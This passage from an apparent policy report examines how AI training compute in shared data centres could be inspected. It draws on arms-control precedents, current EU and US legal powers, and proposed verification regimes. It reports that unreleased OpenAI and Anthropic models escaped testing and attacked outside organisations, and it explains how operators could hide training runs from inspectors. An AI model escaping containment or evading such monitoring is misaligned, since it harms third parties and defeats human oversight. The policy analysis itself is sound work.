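The Act also requires the agreements that govern visits to particular plants to list which computers, records and data inspectors can and can't examine. With a similar list, a data-centre operator could settle the log-off rule before inspectors arrived. The Act also lets a company that loses a secret claim compensation from the US government, which must disprove the claim once the company has made an initial case. This gives companies a remedy that they can't get from the OPCW because of its immunity. A similar right for data centres might persuade some cloud companies to trust a promise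 of confidentiality.

### Nuclear material and the American exclusion

The nuclear system relies on accounting. States without nuclear weapons declare all their nuclear material, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check the amounts with measurements, cameras and seals. Panda and McKeon call this verification inside a state, meant to catch the diversion of civilian material to weapons. They distinguish it from arms control between rivals, which checks that each side keeps to an agreed limit on what it may have. They complain that writers on AI often confuse the two. The difference matters here because compute accounting resembles the IAEA's work, while the security fears in the previous section mostly come from dealings between rivals.

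Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no known major failure in the strongest version of the IAEA's system. An earlier version focused on declared sites and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, most seriously in Iraq before 1991. Governments responded with the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement (model text 1997) that makes it much easier for inspectors to visit places where a state has declared no nuclear material. Inspectors usually give 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours for another building on a site they are already inspecting.

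The Protocol has its own form of managed access, which lets a host restrict a visit to protect commercial secrets, meet safety or security requirements, or stop the spread of knowledge useful for making bombs. The restrictions must still allow the IAEA to give credible assurance that nothing undeclared is going on at the site.

The United States, which may legally have nuclear weapons, accepted the Protocol voluntarily but excluded cases where applying it would give the IAEA access to activities "with direct national security significance", or to places and information associated with them. The United States decides which buildings fall under this exclusion, and the Protocol does not apply to them at all. Under managed access, by contrast, a sensitive building is still covered by the rules, and the host must find another way to reassure the inspectors.

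This does little harm to the nuclear system, since American weapons work is legal and the inspectors aren't there to uncover it. But if a limit on AI training bound the United States and China equally, and each could exclude whatever it considered significant for national security, the 3,000 classified accelerators in the hypothetical facility would not be counted, nor would any others the government chose to classify.

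### Watching the gate at Votkinsk

American and Soviet negotiators protected secrets at the Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk by keeping inspectors outside it. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned the SS-20 missile but allowed the longer-range SS-25, which the factory assembled. The two missiles had similar first stages, so observers could not always tell them apart by size and shape.

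For thirteen years, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory and watched every truck that left (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, 2026). Soviet inspectors did the same at a Hercules plant in Utah. The Americans concentrated on vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile. They could look inside a few missile canisters a year, and later they X-rayed only part of each missile. They were not allowed to tour the production lines.

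This worked because the factory's product was large and had to leave by road. Accelerators also travel by road, though one is small enough for a person to carry. Inspectors at the gate of a data centre could check deliveries against the declared number of chips and catch a truckload of undeclared servers, without learning what any chip was doing. But they could not monitor the facility's product, a trained model, in this way, because it can leave over a fibre-optic cable.

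### Devices that answer yes or no

Nuclear warheads are even harder to inspect without exposing secrets, because the measurements that prove a warhead is real also reveal how it works. Plutonium gives off gamma rays and neutrons. A detailed recording of them shows that plutonium is present, but it can also reveal the plutonium's exact composition and give hints about the warhead's design.

Scientists therefore developed information barriers. A detector and a small computer sit inside a sealed, shielded case. The computer compares the readings with agreed limits, such as a minimum mass of plutonium, and lights a green or red lamp. Nobody sees the readings. American scientists demonstrated such a device to Russian officials at Los Alamos in 2000, using a real weapon component in a closed container. Britain and Norway later built a simpler one together.

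It is difficult to build an information barrier that both sides trust. The host worries that the device secretly stores or transmits the readings, and the inspector worries that it will show a green light whatever is inside the container. Each side has reason to doubt a device supplied by the other. One partial answer is to build several identical copies and let the inspector choose at random which to use and which to take apart. Three decades of research have produced working prototypes, but no arms-reduction treaty has yet used an information barrier to confirm warheads.

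A yes-or-no answer about a computing job would appeal to operators for the same reason. A warhead, however, stays the same while the device examines it, and plutonium has a fixed physical signature. The signs of AI training are less definite, and classifiers have mistaken permitted work for training. Because a barrier would keep both sides from seeing the readings, neither could use them to detect or explain a wrong answer.

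### The biological protocol that failed

The closest precedent for computing may be the Biological Weapons Convention, which has been in force since 1975 but has never had a system for checking compliance. In 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol to add one. The 2001 draft would have required declarations from biodefence programmes and certain laboratories and factories, with visits to some declared sites chosen at random and investigations of suspected violations.

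In July 2001 the chief American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention and the approach behind it. He argued that it would not make compliance easier to verify and would do little to deter a country seeking biological weapons. The equipment that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon, and a small, hidden laboratory might be enough to produce one. The United States also argued that visits would put confidential business information and national security at risk. Drug and biotechnology companies feared that visits would expose their production methods and microbial strains, and visits to biodefence laboratories might reveal which diseases the country could not yet defend against.

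Supporters replied that the draft protected secrets much as the chemical treaty did. Hosts could manage inspectors' access, and the new organisation would have to keep information about civil and military sites confidential. Britain and several other countries had run practice visits at biological sites and found that they could protect commercial information. Supporters also argued that inspections didn't need to catch every violation, because random visits would make cheating riskier and more expensive, and an imperfect system would be better than none.

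The reply about secrecy was good, but it weakened the reply about detection, because each extra right to cover something made a hidden programme harder to detect. The Americans complained that the protocol was both too intrusive and too feeble, which is what Coe and Vaynman's model predicts for a technology where even a revealing inspection gives little assurance.

The United States also had specific secrets to protect. In September 2001 The New York Times reported that American agencies had secretly built a small germ-production plant from commercially available parts and tested a model of a Soviet-designed germ bomb, both for defensive research. At a conference that December, the United States tried to end the negotiating group's mandate. The conference adjourned for a year, and nobody has revived the protocol since.

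### Who inspects whom

Andersson Sundén and colleagues compared 33 arms-control treaties signed between 1959 and 2015, using an Uppsala University database that covers 99 ways of checking compliance with them. In treaties between two countries, the parties inspected each other 95 per cent of the time and used an institution's inspectors 4.9 per cent of the time. Treaties with more members used an institution's inspectors 47.4 per cent of the time. The researchers explain that hundreds of mutual inspections are hard to coordinate, and that rivals find it harder to dismiss a neutral body's findings as political.

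Institutions also used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other. For example, the IAEA has cameras and seals at declared sites, and the organisation that monitors nuclear tests has a worldwide network of 337 facilities. By contrast, all ten clauses that forbid interference with satellites and other national surveillance, and all seven bans on concealment, were in two-party treaties.

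Andersson Sundén and colleagues take this as strong precedent for an international AI inspectorate that relies mainly on continuous monitoring, but the figures support a more modest conclusion. Institutions supplied the inspectors in slightly less than half of the multilateral cases, so governments often chose another arrangement. The link with remote monitoring could also come from the subject of the treaties, because nuclear material stays in place where cameras can watch it, and underground explosions can be detected from across the world. A database of agreements also records what negotiators accepted rather than what worked, and it can't explain failures such as the biological protocol, which never became an agreement.

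### What carries over to computing

The methods for counting items carry over best to data centres. Inspectors can match accelerators to serial numbers, seal racks, watch deliveries and choose halls at random, much as they do with missiles and nuclear fuel. Hidden chips are harder to find than hidden uranium or plutonium because they give off no radiation. There is a precedent for declaring locations, though. Baker notes that nearly all states have disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy sites, and that the United States and the Soviet Union shared those of their nuclear weapon bases.

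The chemical treaty's rule about quantity could carry over too. A company with a hundred tonnes of phosgene and no plastics business would have to explain why, and so would a university with 20,000 accelerators and one small climate group. Most chemical inspections are at plants that make neither sarin nor any other listed chemical, so inspectors have long experience of judging whether a legitimate business matches its declaration. That experience qualifies the contrast Andersson Sundén and colleagues draw between sarin, which has no civilian use, and a GPU cluster, which can train either a medical model or a cyberweapon.

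Checking what the chips do is much harder, because the work leaves little behind. In August 2025 OPCW inspectors took a sample at an undeclared Syrian location and found a chemical warfare agent and its breakdown products. An accelerator, by contrast, is physically the same whether it trained a forbidden model last week or simulated the weather. The remaining evidence is in logs and saved files, which the operator can edit or delete. An operator could also stop a training run and start a simulation within minutes of learning that inspectors were coming, so even the two-hour notice in the nuclear system would be too long. Inspectors would need records made while the job was running, in a form the operator could not alter afterwards.

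Staffing would also be difficult. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put inspectors' pay at the IAEA and the OPCW at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer working on advanced AI may earn between $500,000 and $3 million. The OPCW also generally limits its staff to seven years, so it loses experienced people. AI inspectors would have to revise their procedures every year or two, whereas chemical weapons have changed so little that rules from 1997 still largely work.

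Baker argues that, with enough preparation, the main problems of checking AI chips would be no worse than ones nuclear inspectors have already managed. But that preparation includes most of the problem, which is inventing a secure, affordable way to check chips without exposing the work on them. His other proposal, to start with a limited system and expand it, has more historical support. Nuclear inspections began with research reactors and spread to all of a country's nuclear sites, and American and Soviet inspectors checked intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. Data centre inspectors might similarly start by counting the chips in purely commercial halls. Stopping there would be dangerous, since Iraq came close to a nuclear bomb while inspectors were checking its declared sites.

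## Who may already inspect a data centre, and what is exempt?

European officials can already enter some shared data centres, and private auditors visit many more, but none of them checks whether the declared jobs account for all the computing. Financial supervisors have the strongest right of entry, because they want to know whether a cloud company's failure could stop banks from working. The EU's AI regulators gained a narrower right in July 2026. Other checks cover a model, a company's procedures or the location of exported chips.

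### Access to a model

The EU AI Act distinguishes between a general-purpose model, which is the trained network, and an AI system, which is a product, such as a chatbot, that may be built on such a model. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has different powers over each.

*Article 92* lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model, either to judge compliance when the developer's documents are not enough or to investigate a serious risk across the EU. The Commission can demand access through a programming interface or other technical means, including the source code, and can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation.

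The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed rules for this power. Access can extend to the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it and everything the developer's own employees can reach. The Commission can also order the developer to switch off logs that would record what the evaluators did. In arms-control inspections, by contrast, the host usually watches the inspectors closely. Switching off the logs makes it harder for the developer to adapt its model to the test, but leaves the developer with less evidence if a secret leaks.

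None of this gives the evaluators a right to enter a building. The rules describe technical access, although the word "infrastructure" might suggest a data centre. The model's developer must provide that access. A developer that rents its chips could probably show evaluators the servers it uses, but it could not open the cloud company's network equipment, which also carries other tenants' work.

The AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Ansari points out that the EU relies on developers to report this figure and has no independent technical way to check it. Evaluators could roughly estimate it by multiplying the number of weights by the number of word fragments in the training text, and then by six. A model with 100 billion weights would cross the threshold at about 17 trillion fragments. Evaluators would first have to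 know that the model existed. With full access, they could count the weights themselves, but they would probably need the developer's records to learn how much text it was trained on.

### The AI Office's right of entry

The AI Office's right to enter buildings comes from an amendment to the AI Act, in force since 27 July, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces. Under the new Article 75a (Future of Life Institute, *Article 75a*), officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, examine and copy records, question staff and seal rooms. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* compared the inspection powers in an earlier draft to those in competition law.

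This right applies to AI systems, not to general-purpose models themselves. The European Commission's *Article 75* gives the AI Office responsibility for most systems whose developer also made the underlying model, and for AI in very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities remain responsible for some systems, including those that help run critical infrastructure or the courts.

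A company that refuses an inspection risks a penalty of up to 5 per cent of its average daily income or turnover for each day it refuses. For a company with a turnover of €36.5 billion a year, that could be €5 million a day. National authorities must help the inspectors, with police if necessary. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the judge can check that the inspection is not arbitrary or excessive, but cannot demand the case file or review whether the inspection is necessary. This permission is much easier to get than the criminal warrant that American law requires for a chemical challenge inspection.

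The law is less clear about when "premises" would include a data centre. The AI Act uses the word "operator" for companies that supply or use AI, not for companies that run data centres. Google develops models, sells products built on them and runs its own data centres in Europe, so the inspection power seems to cover those buildings. It does not cover a landlord that only rents out space. The EU product-safety law behind the power covers premises that a company "uses" for its business, which suggests that a hall rented by an AI developer would count, but the power is too new for courts to have settled the question.

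Inside a shared building, officials can examine material relevant to their task, which would not normally include a weather service's simulations on the next rack. They also cannot enter premises outside the EU, so they could inspect an AI company's office in Dublin but not its data centre in Texas.

The AI Office also has few people for this work. When its powers over general-purpose models took effect in August, the unit responsible had 36 staff, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*.

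### Protection for secrets, including other people's

Article 78 of the AI Act requires everyone who applies the Act to protect trade secrets and source code. Recital 167 adds national security interests and classified information. Before appointing an outside expert, the Commission must consider any contracts the expert has had with AI companies in at least the previous 12 months, and assess the expert's security procedures. The AI Office can use what it collects under Article 75a only for the purposes of the Act.

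These rules protect the company under investigation better than they protect third parties. If the Commission moves towards fining a model's developer, the developer has a right to see the evidence. The developer itself gets redacted copies, but its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the full documents under a secrecy agreement. A cloud company's records about an AI developer could therefore reach that developer's lawyers, including any information in those records about other tenants.

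The Commission can withhold a document in exceptional cases. It can also require whoever supplied the document to justify each claim of secrecy, and may treat the information as public if they don't. The chemical weapons treaty's ban on recording irrelevant information would protect a bank better.

### Work for the military and intelligence services

The AI Act does not apply to AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whoever runs them, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*. The Future of Life Institute's *Recital 24* justifies the military exclusion by the special character of defence policy under the EU treaties.

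The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion considerably. A company that sells one chatbot to hospitals and a defence ministry still has to follow the rules for its civilian product. But if the ministry runs its own version only for military work, that version is exempt, even in a commercial data centre.

The AI Act excludes national security but not public security, and a post on the legal site Verfassungsblog points out that the two can be hard to separate in practice. An interior ministry might, for example, use the same system for counter-terrorism intelligence and ordinary policing. The Act also leaves member states responsible for national security, so a government that called the whole system a national security matter would be in a strong position to keep inspectors away.

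The exclusion depends on a system's purpose, not on where it runs. The 3,000 classified accelerators in the imaginary facility would be outside the AI Act while they ran a purely military system, but not if the ministry let a civilian agency use it.

### Research, and the planned investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

The research exclusion may matter more than the military one, because AI developers can use it too. It is now the main legal question in the Commission's first big cases under the AI Act. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that unreleased models had left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reported that a model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

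OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office found the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026, citing Euronews). By early December, it had not opened a formal investigation of either company. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that an investigation could open in December or January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

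Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market or enters service, but not testing in real-world conditions. Article 2(6) exempts models and systems made and used solely for scientific research. The Act does not directly address models that a company uses only internally.

Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, argues that the Act generally applies once a developer uses AI internally, unless the AI is solely for scientific research. He relies partly on the definition of "putting into service", which includes supplying a system for the company's "own use in the Union". This reading is reasonable, but it may not cover a model that a company uses only in its American offices. Pistillo calls the question open and notes that a Californian law, by contrast, explicitly covers internal use.

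The European Commission has not settled whether internal use of a model is exempt from the AI Act. It told MLex (2026) that internal use, such as the testing at OpenAI and Anthropic, might count as placing a model on the market, and that it would judge each incident separately. Yet its public summary, *Scope and objectives*, describes research and development before release as exempt. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, objected that deciding case by case did not give enough legal certainty.

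People familiar with the planned investigations told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Lawyers have questioned this because both incidents happened during testing. The Commission's case seems stronger for what the models did after they escaped, since the exclusion does not cover real-world testing, though an accidental escape is not obviously a "test".

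The outcome will affect data centre inspections well beyond these two cases. Under a broad reading of the exclusion, a developer could call a huge training run research until it released the model, and never have to explain a model it kept for itself. Releasing the model would bring the earlier work back into view, because developers of the most powerful models have to assess risks across a model's whole life, including development. The gap is therefore largest for models that a company never releases.

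The July rules allow the AI Office to take urgent interim measures, including preventing a model from being made available. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer, therefore seems to have understated its powers when he told MLex that it cannot keep a model off the European market and that fines are the most it can impose. But he is right that a model may remain accessible over the internet whatever the AI Office orders.

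### Financial supervisors in the cloud

Banks and insurers run much of their work on rented computers, so one cloud company's failure could disrupt many of them at once. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, therefore lets financial supervisors inspect technology companies they designate as critical.

Under DORA, supervisors can enter any of a critical company's business premises, including "operation centres" (Springlex, *Article 39 Inspections*, 2022), and can seal rooms and records (Advisera, *Article 39*). They must give reasonable notice unless there is an emergency or a warning would defeat the purpose of the visit, and the company must submit to the inspection. The inspectors come from the EU's financial supervisory authorities and the national authorities that oversee the affected banks (Springlex, *Article 40 Ongoing oversight*,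 2022).

In November 2025 the European authorities designated 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. They also designated Equinix and Digital Realty, which rent data centre space to many businesses for their own machines. Supervisors can therefore enter some of the most widely shared data centres in Europe.

DORA limits the inspection to systems, networks, devices and data that are used for, or contribute to, services to financial firms. Shared cooling, network switches and management software would presumably qualify, even though other tenants depend on them too. A university's climate model would not qualify, nor would a classified system on separate machines, so DORA needs no special exemption to keep inspectors away from most military work.

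According to Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, banks have their own audit rights and must decide in advance how often to use them and which areas to examine. Under DORA, if an audit might affect a cloud company's other customers, the bank and the cloud company can agree on another form of assurance, such as an independent auditor's report instead of a visit.

Supervisors can inspect a site outside the EU only if the company consents and the local authorities do not object. The penalty for refusing to cooperate is up to 1 per cent of average daily turnover per day for no more than six months, which is lower than under the AI Act.

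DORA is a useful answer to operators who argue that they cannot admit any outside inspector because other tenants share the building. But its inspectors have an easier task than AI inspectors, because they can test backups, recovery plans and staff access without learning what any job computes. Unlike most tenants in an AI inspection, the banks also benefit, because they would suffer if the service failed.

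### What a security auditor sees

Most large cloud companies also pay for security audits, because business and government customers ask for them. The most familiar commercial audit is SOC 2, which follows a standard from the American accountants' professional body. An accounting firm examines whether a company's controls protect its service. All SOC 2 audits cover security, and the client can add availability, confidentiality, privacy and the accuracy of processing. The simpler version assesses the design of the controls on one date, while the more demanding one tests whether they worked over a period, often six months or a year.

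A SOC 2 auditor typically reads policies, interviews staff and checks samples of records, such as visitor logs and access requests. The auditor may also tour the building. But if the client rents space from another company, the client's report can leave out the landlord's controls and refer the reader to the landlord's own audit.

Sampling is much better at finding widespread carelessness than rare violations. If staff handled 10 of 1,000 access requests improperly and an auditor checked 25 at random, the auditor would have about a 22 per cent chance of finding at least one of the ten. A single hidden training run would be even easier to miss, and a SOC 2 auditor would not be looking for one.

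FedRAMP is the US government's programme for approving cloud services that handle federal information. Accredited private assessors traditionally test a service against a long government list of security controls, which cover locks and visitor records as well as software. The cloud company must then keep reporting on its security. FedRAMP covers only unclassified information, so Amazon's top-secret region, for example, goes through separate government procedures that the public cannot see.

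These audits show that outsiders can work regularly in shared facilities without reading customers' files. They could also support an AI inspection, since reliable access logs would help show that nobody had tampered with a sensor.

### American checks on exported chips

US export controls still apply to certain advanced AI chips after they leave the country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces the controls, can send officials to check that a foreign buyer has the chips and uses them as it promised. These officials cannot force entry to a building abroad, so a visit needs the cooperation of the buyer and its government. The main pressure on a reluctant buyer is the risk of losing future supplies.

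*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) describes on-site inspections as effective but expensive, and best kept for high-risk exports. BIS has a small budget, outdated technology, and no system for accrediting private auditors to help it. Remote video tours would be cheaper, but a dishonest buyer could stage them or fake the video with AI.

Avellar also describes a way to check a chip's location from a distance. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the message being sent, the chip must be within roughly 1,000 kilometres. The check should be acceptable to operators and tenants because it reveals almost nothing about the work on the chip, but this also means it cannot show whether the chip is training a model.

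A chip's location became less useful as evidence once Chinese companies could rent chips in other countries. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a November 2026 article in The Business Times, described how Chinese laboratories had used Nvidia chips in overseas data centres without importing them. Since 19 November, a US rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

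To enforce this rule, BIS would need to know who a data centre's customers are and how much computing each one gets, but not what they compute. An operator could supply this information from billing records, but a Chinese customer could rent through a company registered elsewhere. Avellar's suggested checks on ownership and lines of business might catch some of these arrangements. Chemical inspectors similarly ask whether a company's stocks fit its declared business.

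### Auditors and tests that companies have promised

The newest American commitments are voluntary. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The deadline implements an accord that companies signed with President Trump in September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until a month later, on 31 January 2027.

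Auditors of this kind could examine how a company decides to train or release a model, which cannot be learned from a power meter. Their access to computing sites will presumably depend on their contracts. Amazon and Microsoft run many of the data centres that AI developers rent, but they are not among the six. An auditor might therefore have full access to a developer's staff and records but still need a cloud company's permission to see the machines.

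The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November, is weaker still. Its signatories promise outside testing of AI "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reported that the agreement has no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Outside testing also doesn't require a visit to the data centre where the model runs.

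### The imaginary facility under existing rules

| Check | What it reaches | Entry to the building | What falls outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU model evaluation | The model | No | Research before release, though its limits are in dispute |
| EU AI Office inspection | The company and its records | Yes, within the EU | Purely military systems; most unrelated tenants |
| DORA inspection | The building and equipment that serves financial firms | Yes, with consent needed outside the EU | Work unconnected with financial services |
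| SOC 2 and FedRAMP audits | Security procedures | By agreement | Customers' jobs; classified work |
| US export checks | Chips, their location and their users | With local cooperation | Chips the controls don't cover |
| White House accord audits | The company's internal controls | Depends on the contract | Companies that did not agree |
| Paris Call testing | The model | No | Whatever signatories consider inappropriate to test |

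Suppose the imaginary facility with 20,000 accelerators is in the EU, its operator is on the DORA list, and one of its rental customers is a bank. The AI developer sells a chatbot built on its own model. The AI Office could evaluate the model and might be able to enter the developer's hall. Financial supervisors could enter the building and examine the equipment that serves the bank.

Neither would have much reason to look at the 3,000 accelerators in the simulation block. If a tenant there secretly trained a model with 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the security auditor would probably see only that the tenant had logged in properly. The AI Act would apply if the tenant later released the model in the EU, but perhaps not if the tenant never released it.

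The classified block would be outside both EU laws if it did purely military work and shared no equipment with the bank's service. Neither law requires anyone to count the block's accelerators or to check from outside that its work stays military. If the ministry rented another 2,000 accelerators from the commercial block for a month, the exemption would also cover the military systems it ran there. An inspector who arrived the following month would find only the next customer's work.

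## What inspection regimes have been proposed for AI computing?

Researchers have proposed several regimes for inspecting AI computing, but none is in use. Most follow roughly the same steps as the chemical weapons treaty. The owner declares its machines, inspectors check the declaration, and they get closer access if they find something they cannot explain. The designs differ mainly in how much they rely on equipment, resident inspectors or remote monitoring. All are clearer about AI work than about the other work in a shared building, and they offer little help with classified machines.

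### The first designs

Later designs borrow heavily from Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes the procedure. An operator keeps a full record of each training run, called a training transcript, which includes the data, the settings and copies of the model saved along the way. The chips occasionally save a snapshot of their memory, or a short digital fingerprint of it. Inspectors check that the transcript accounts for the snapshots, and re-run short stretches of the training in a data centre that both sides trust. Each run has to start from provably random numbers, so that a developer can't pass off one large run as several small ones.

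This procedure needs few samples. If a hidden run used 1,000 of the 20,000 accelerators in the imaginary facility, snapshots from 60 randomly chosen chips would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one from that run. But only about half of the 60 would come from the AI developer's block. On average, nine would come from the scientific simulations and nine from the classified block. Somebody would have to explain those too, and a training transcript can't explain a storm simulation.

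*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten ways to detect forbidden training runs or data centres. Some, such as satellite images and customs records, don't need the host's permission. Others rely on inspections or on chips that report their own location or use. Inspectors visiting a data centre would match chips to the declared inventory, read activity logs, examine training records and look for tampering. An agreement could also station inspectors at a site permanently or allow visits at short notice.

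An inspection regime could protect trade secrets by giving inspectors enough access to rule out a forbidden training run but not enough to see exactly what the chips are doing. Wasil and colleagues don't explain how to limit access this way in a building that also runs non-AI work. They also expect that inspectors could detect forbidden training only if chips kept activity logs, which a dishonest operator might falsify.

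Their precedent for routine visits is New START, the American-Russian nuclear treaty, which allowed 18 inspections a year. That many visits would cover only a small share of data centres. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate of about 500 data centres worldwide with a capacity above 10 megawatts. If one country had 250 of them, 18 random visits would give each site a 7 per cent chance of being inspected that year, so some form of recording would have to continue between visits.

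### Six layers of checks

Baker and colleagues propose the most detailed design. It begins with two confidential declarations from organisations that own or use large numbers of AI chips. One covers the machines they own, and the other covers how they use them, including the model weights, data and code involved. Protected equipment tests the second declaration and gives inspectors little more than the result, so they don't normally read the declaration itself.

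*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) suggests a longer hardware declaration, modelled on the inventories of nuclear material that states give the IAEA. It could list processors, memory, storage, network equipment and cooling systems as well as AI chips. In a shared building, the declaration would cover much of the other tenants' equipment, although compute accounting mainly requires information about the AI chips.

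After the declarations, the verifier must establish four things: that the declared jobs really ran, that they complied with the rules, that the known machines did no other substantial work, and that there are no large hidden clusters. Baker and colleagues point out that a cheat will target whichever check is easiest to evade. If the verifier had a 90 per cent chance of detecting each of three kinds of cheating but a 20 per cent chance of detecting the fourth, a sensible cheat would choose the fourth.

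They propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle cover all four tasks.

| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Chips keep signed records of what they ran | Current chips are probably not secure enough |
| Network taps | Devices sample the data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Physical sensors | Readings such as power show how much work was done, and trusted computers re-run parts of declared jobs | Small violations can hide in the margin of error |
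| Whistleblower programmes | Employees can report violations in private | A few loyal accomplices may keep quiet |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistent answers | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Governments use spies and intercepted messages | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

If three independent layers each had a 40 per cent chance of detecting a violation, together they would have a 78 per cent chance. But a government that controls the building, the suppliers and the staff could weaken several layers at once, so the true figure would probably be lower. Baker and colleagues reply that defeating the technical layers requires extra people, any of whom might reveal the violation.

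The technical layers would also be slow to install. Chips with poor security features might have to be replaced, and buying 4 million new ones at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Sensors can be added to existing chips, but precise accounting might require one on every chip. The three layers that rely on people could start much sooner.

Under the whistleblower programme, employees would regularly visit a building secured by the verifier, where each could privately compare parts of the employer's declaration with what they knew. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so that the length of a visit wouldn't reveal who had reported something. OpenAI named 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model and Google named 1,254 for Gemini, so a secret project on that scale would have had many potential witnesses, though automation may reduce the number. The method also looks weak for a classified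 block, because its staff could normally be prosecuted for describing their work to a foreign inspector.

### Accounting for work that isn't AI

Baker and colleagues require the host to account for non-AI jobs on AI chips, and outline several ways to do so. The host could move the job to ordinary processors, or use a neural network for the task so that inspectors can check it as AI. Neither option would suit a laboratory that bought accelerators to run exact simulations quickly.

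Inspectors could instead re-run part of the simulation, as they would with a training run, or use its code or data traffic to judge whether it is AI. Re-running seems most promising for large scientific jobs, but someone would have to develop a procedure for each major kind of simulation. If the job isn't sensitive, the owner could show it to the inspectors. A university might agree to that, but a drug company probably wouldn't.

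Baker and colleagues also suggest checking whether the declared work makes sense for the organisation. A large AI company that claimed to have spent $1 billion on weather simulation would look suspicious. This check would cost little and expose little sensitive information, but it wouldn't catch a national laboratory that trained a model and declared it as a simulation the laboratory might plausibly run.

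Operators can also hide work in a building with several kinds of machine. In a simplified example from Baker and colleagues, one server can do either 100 units of job A or 200 of job B, while a second can do 200 of A or 100 of B. The operator declares 100 units of each job, as if each server had done the job it is worse at. In fact, each did the job it is better at, so the operator completed another 100 units of each without declaring them. Inspectors could require operators to assign jobs efficiently, but this would be hard to enforce in a shared data centre, where tenants have their own reasons for choosing a machine.

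Re-running a job also requires someone to keep its data, which may include medical records or classified intelligence. Baker and colleagues suggest letting the data's owners store it themselves, keeping it for only a few days, or keeping only a random sample. These measures reduce the risk of a leak from storage, but a defence ministry might still refuse to let a foreign government's test equipment process the data. The design has no separate procedure for classified buildings.

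### From a question to a shutdown

Baker and colleagues propose that if a reading doesn't match a declaration, the verifier would first ask for an explanation. It would then carry out a focused investigation of the site or people concerned, with more frequent sampling. After that, the two sides could let the tests release more information, or let more people examine the declarations, starting with the host's own employees. The verifier's staff might eventually read the code. In an extreme case, the verifier could demand a temporary shutdown of the suspect machines. The other parties could also impose a partial penalty while the evidence remained uncertain.

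Most of these steps resemble managed access, since the host gives up more secrecy only as the suspicion becomes harder to explain. A shutdown is different because it hurts tenants who have done nothing wrong. Turning off all 20,000 accelerators in the imaginary facility would stop the scientific simulations and cost about $960,000 a day, at the rental price of $2 per chip-hour that Baker and colleagues use in one estimate. Scher and Thiergart suggest unplugging only the AI chips and checking this with cameras, but that doesn't help if the simulations use the same chips.

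The verifier would also need to decide whether to blame the tenant, the operator or the government. Baker and colleagues propose making cloud companies and host governments report violations they could reasonably be expected to notice. A prompt report would suggest that the tenant acted alone, while failure to report would be evidence against whoever should have reported the violation. This seems fair for a run on thousands of chips, but it would be harsh on a cloud company that has promised its customers never to look at their work, unless the rule specified what the company had to monitor.

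### Sending people instead of waiting for technology

Scher and Thiergart wrote their report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favours an international halt to the development of more advanced AI. They argue that physical access can often substitute for technology that isn't ready.

One proposed regime starts with a register of AI chips and their locations. Inspectors visit sites to check a random sample of chips against the register, install cameras, and monitor what enters and leaves. They can then rule out sites whose chips are too few or too weak for a large training run. At the remaining sites, operators log their jobs, and inspectors verify enough of them to show that the unexplained chip time would not be enough for a violation.

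MIRI's *Summary* of the report, published in March 2026, states that inspectors could start counting chips and setting up cameras almost immediately. Confirming what jobs the chips run would take longer, because it requires re-running jobs in a data centre that both sides trust. Scher and Thiergart estimate that building one would take one to six years. They have low confidence in these estimates, which assume that governments would respond as forcefully as the United States did after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

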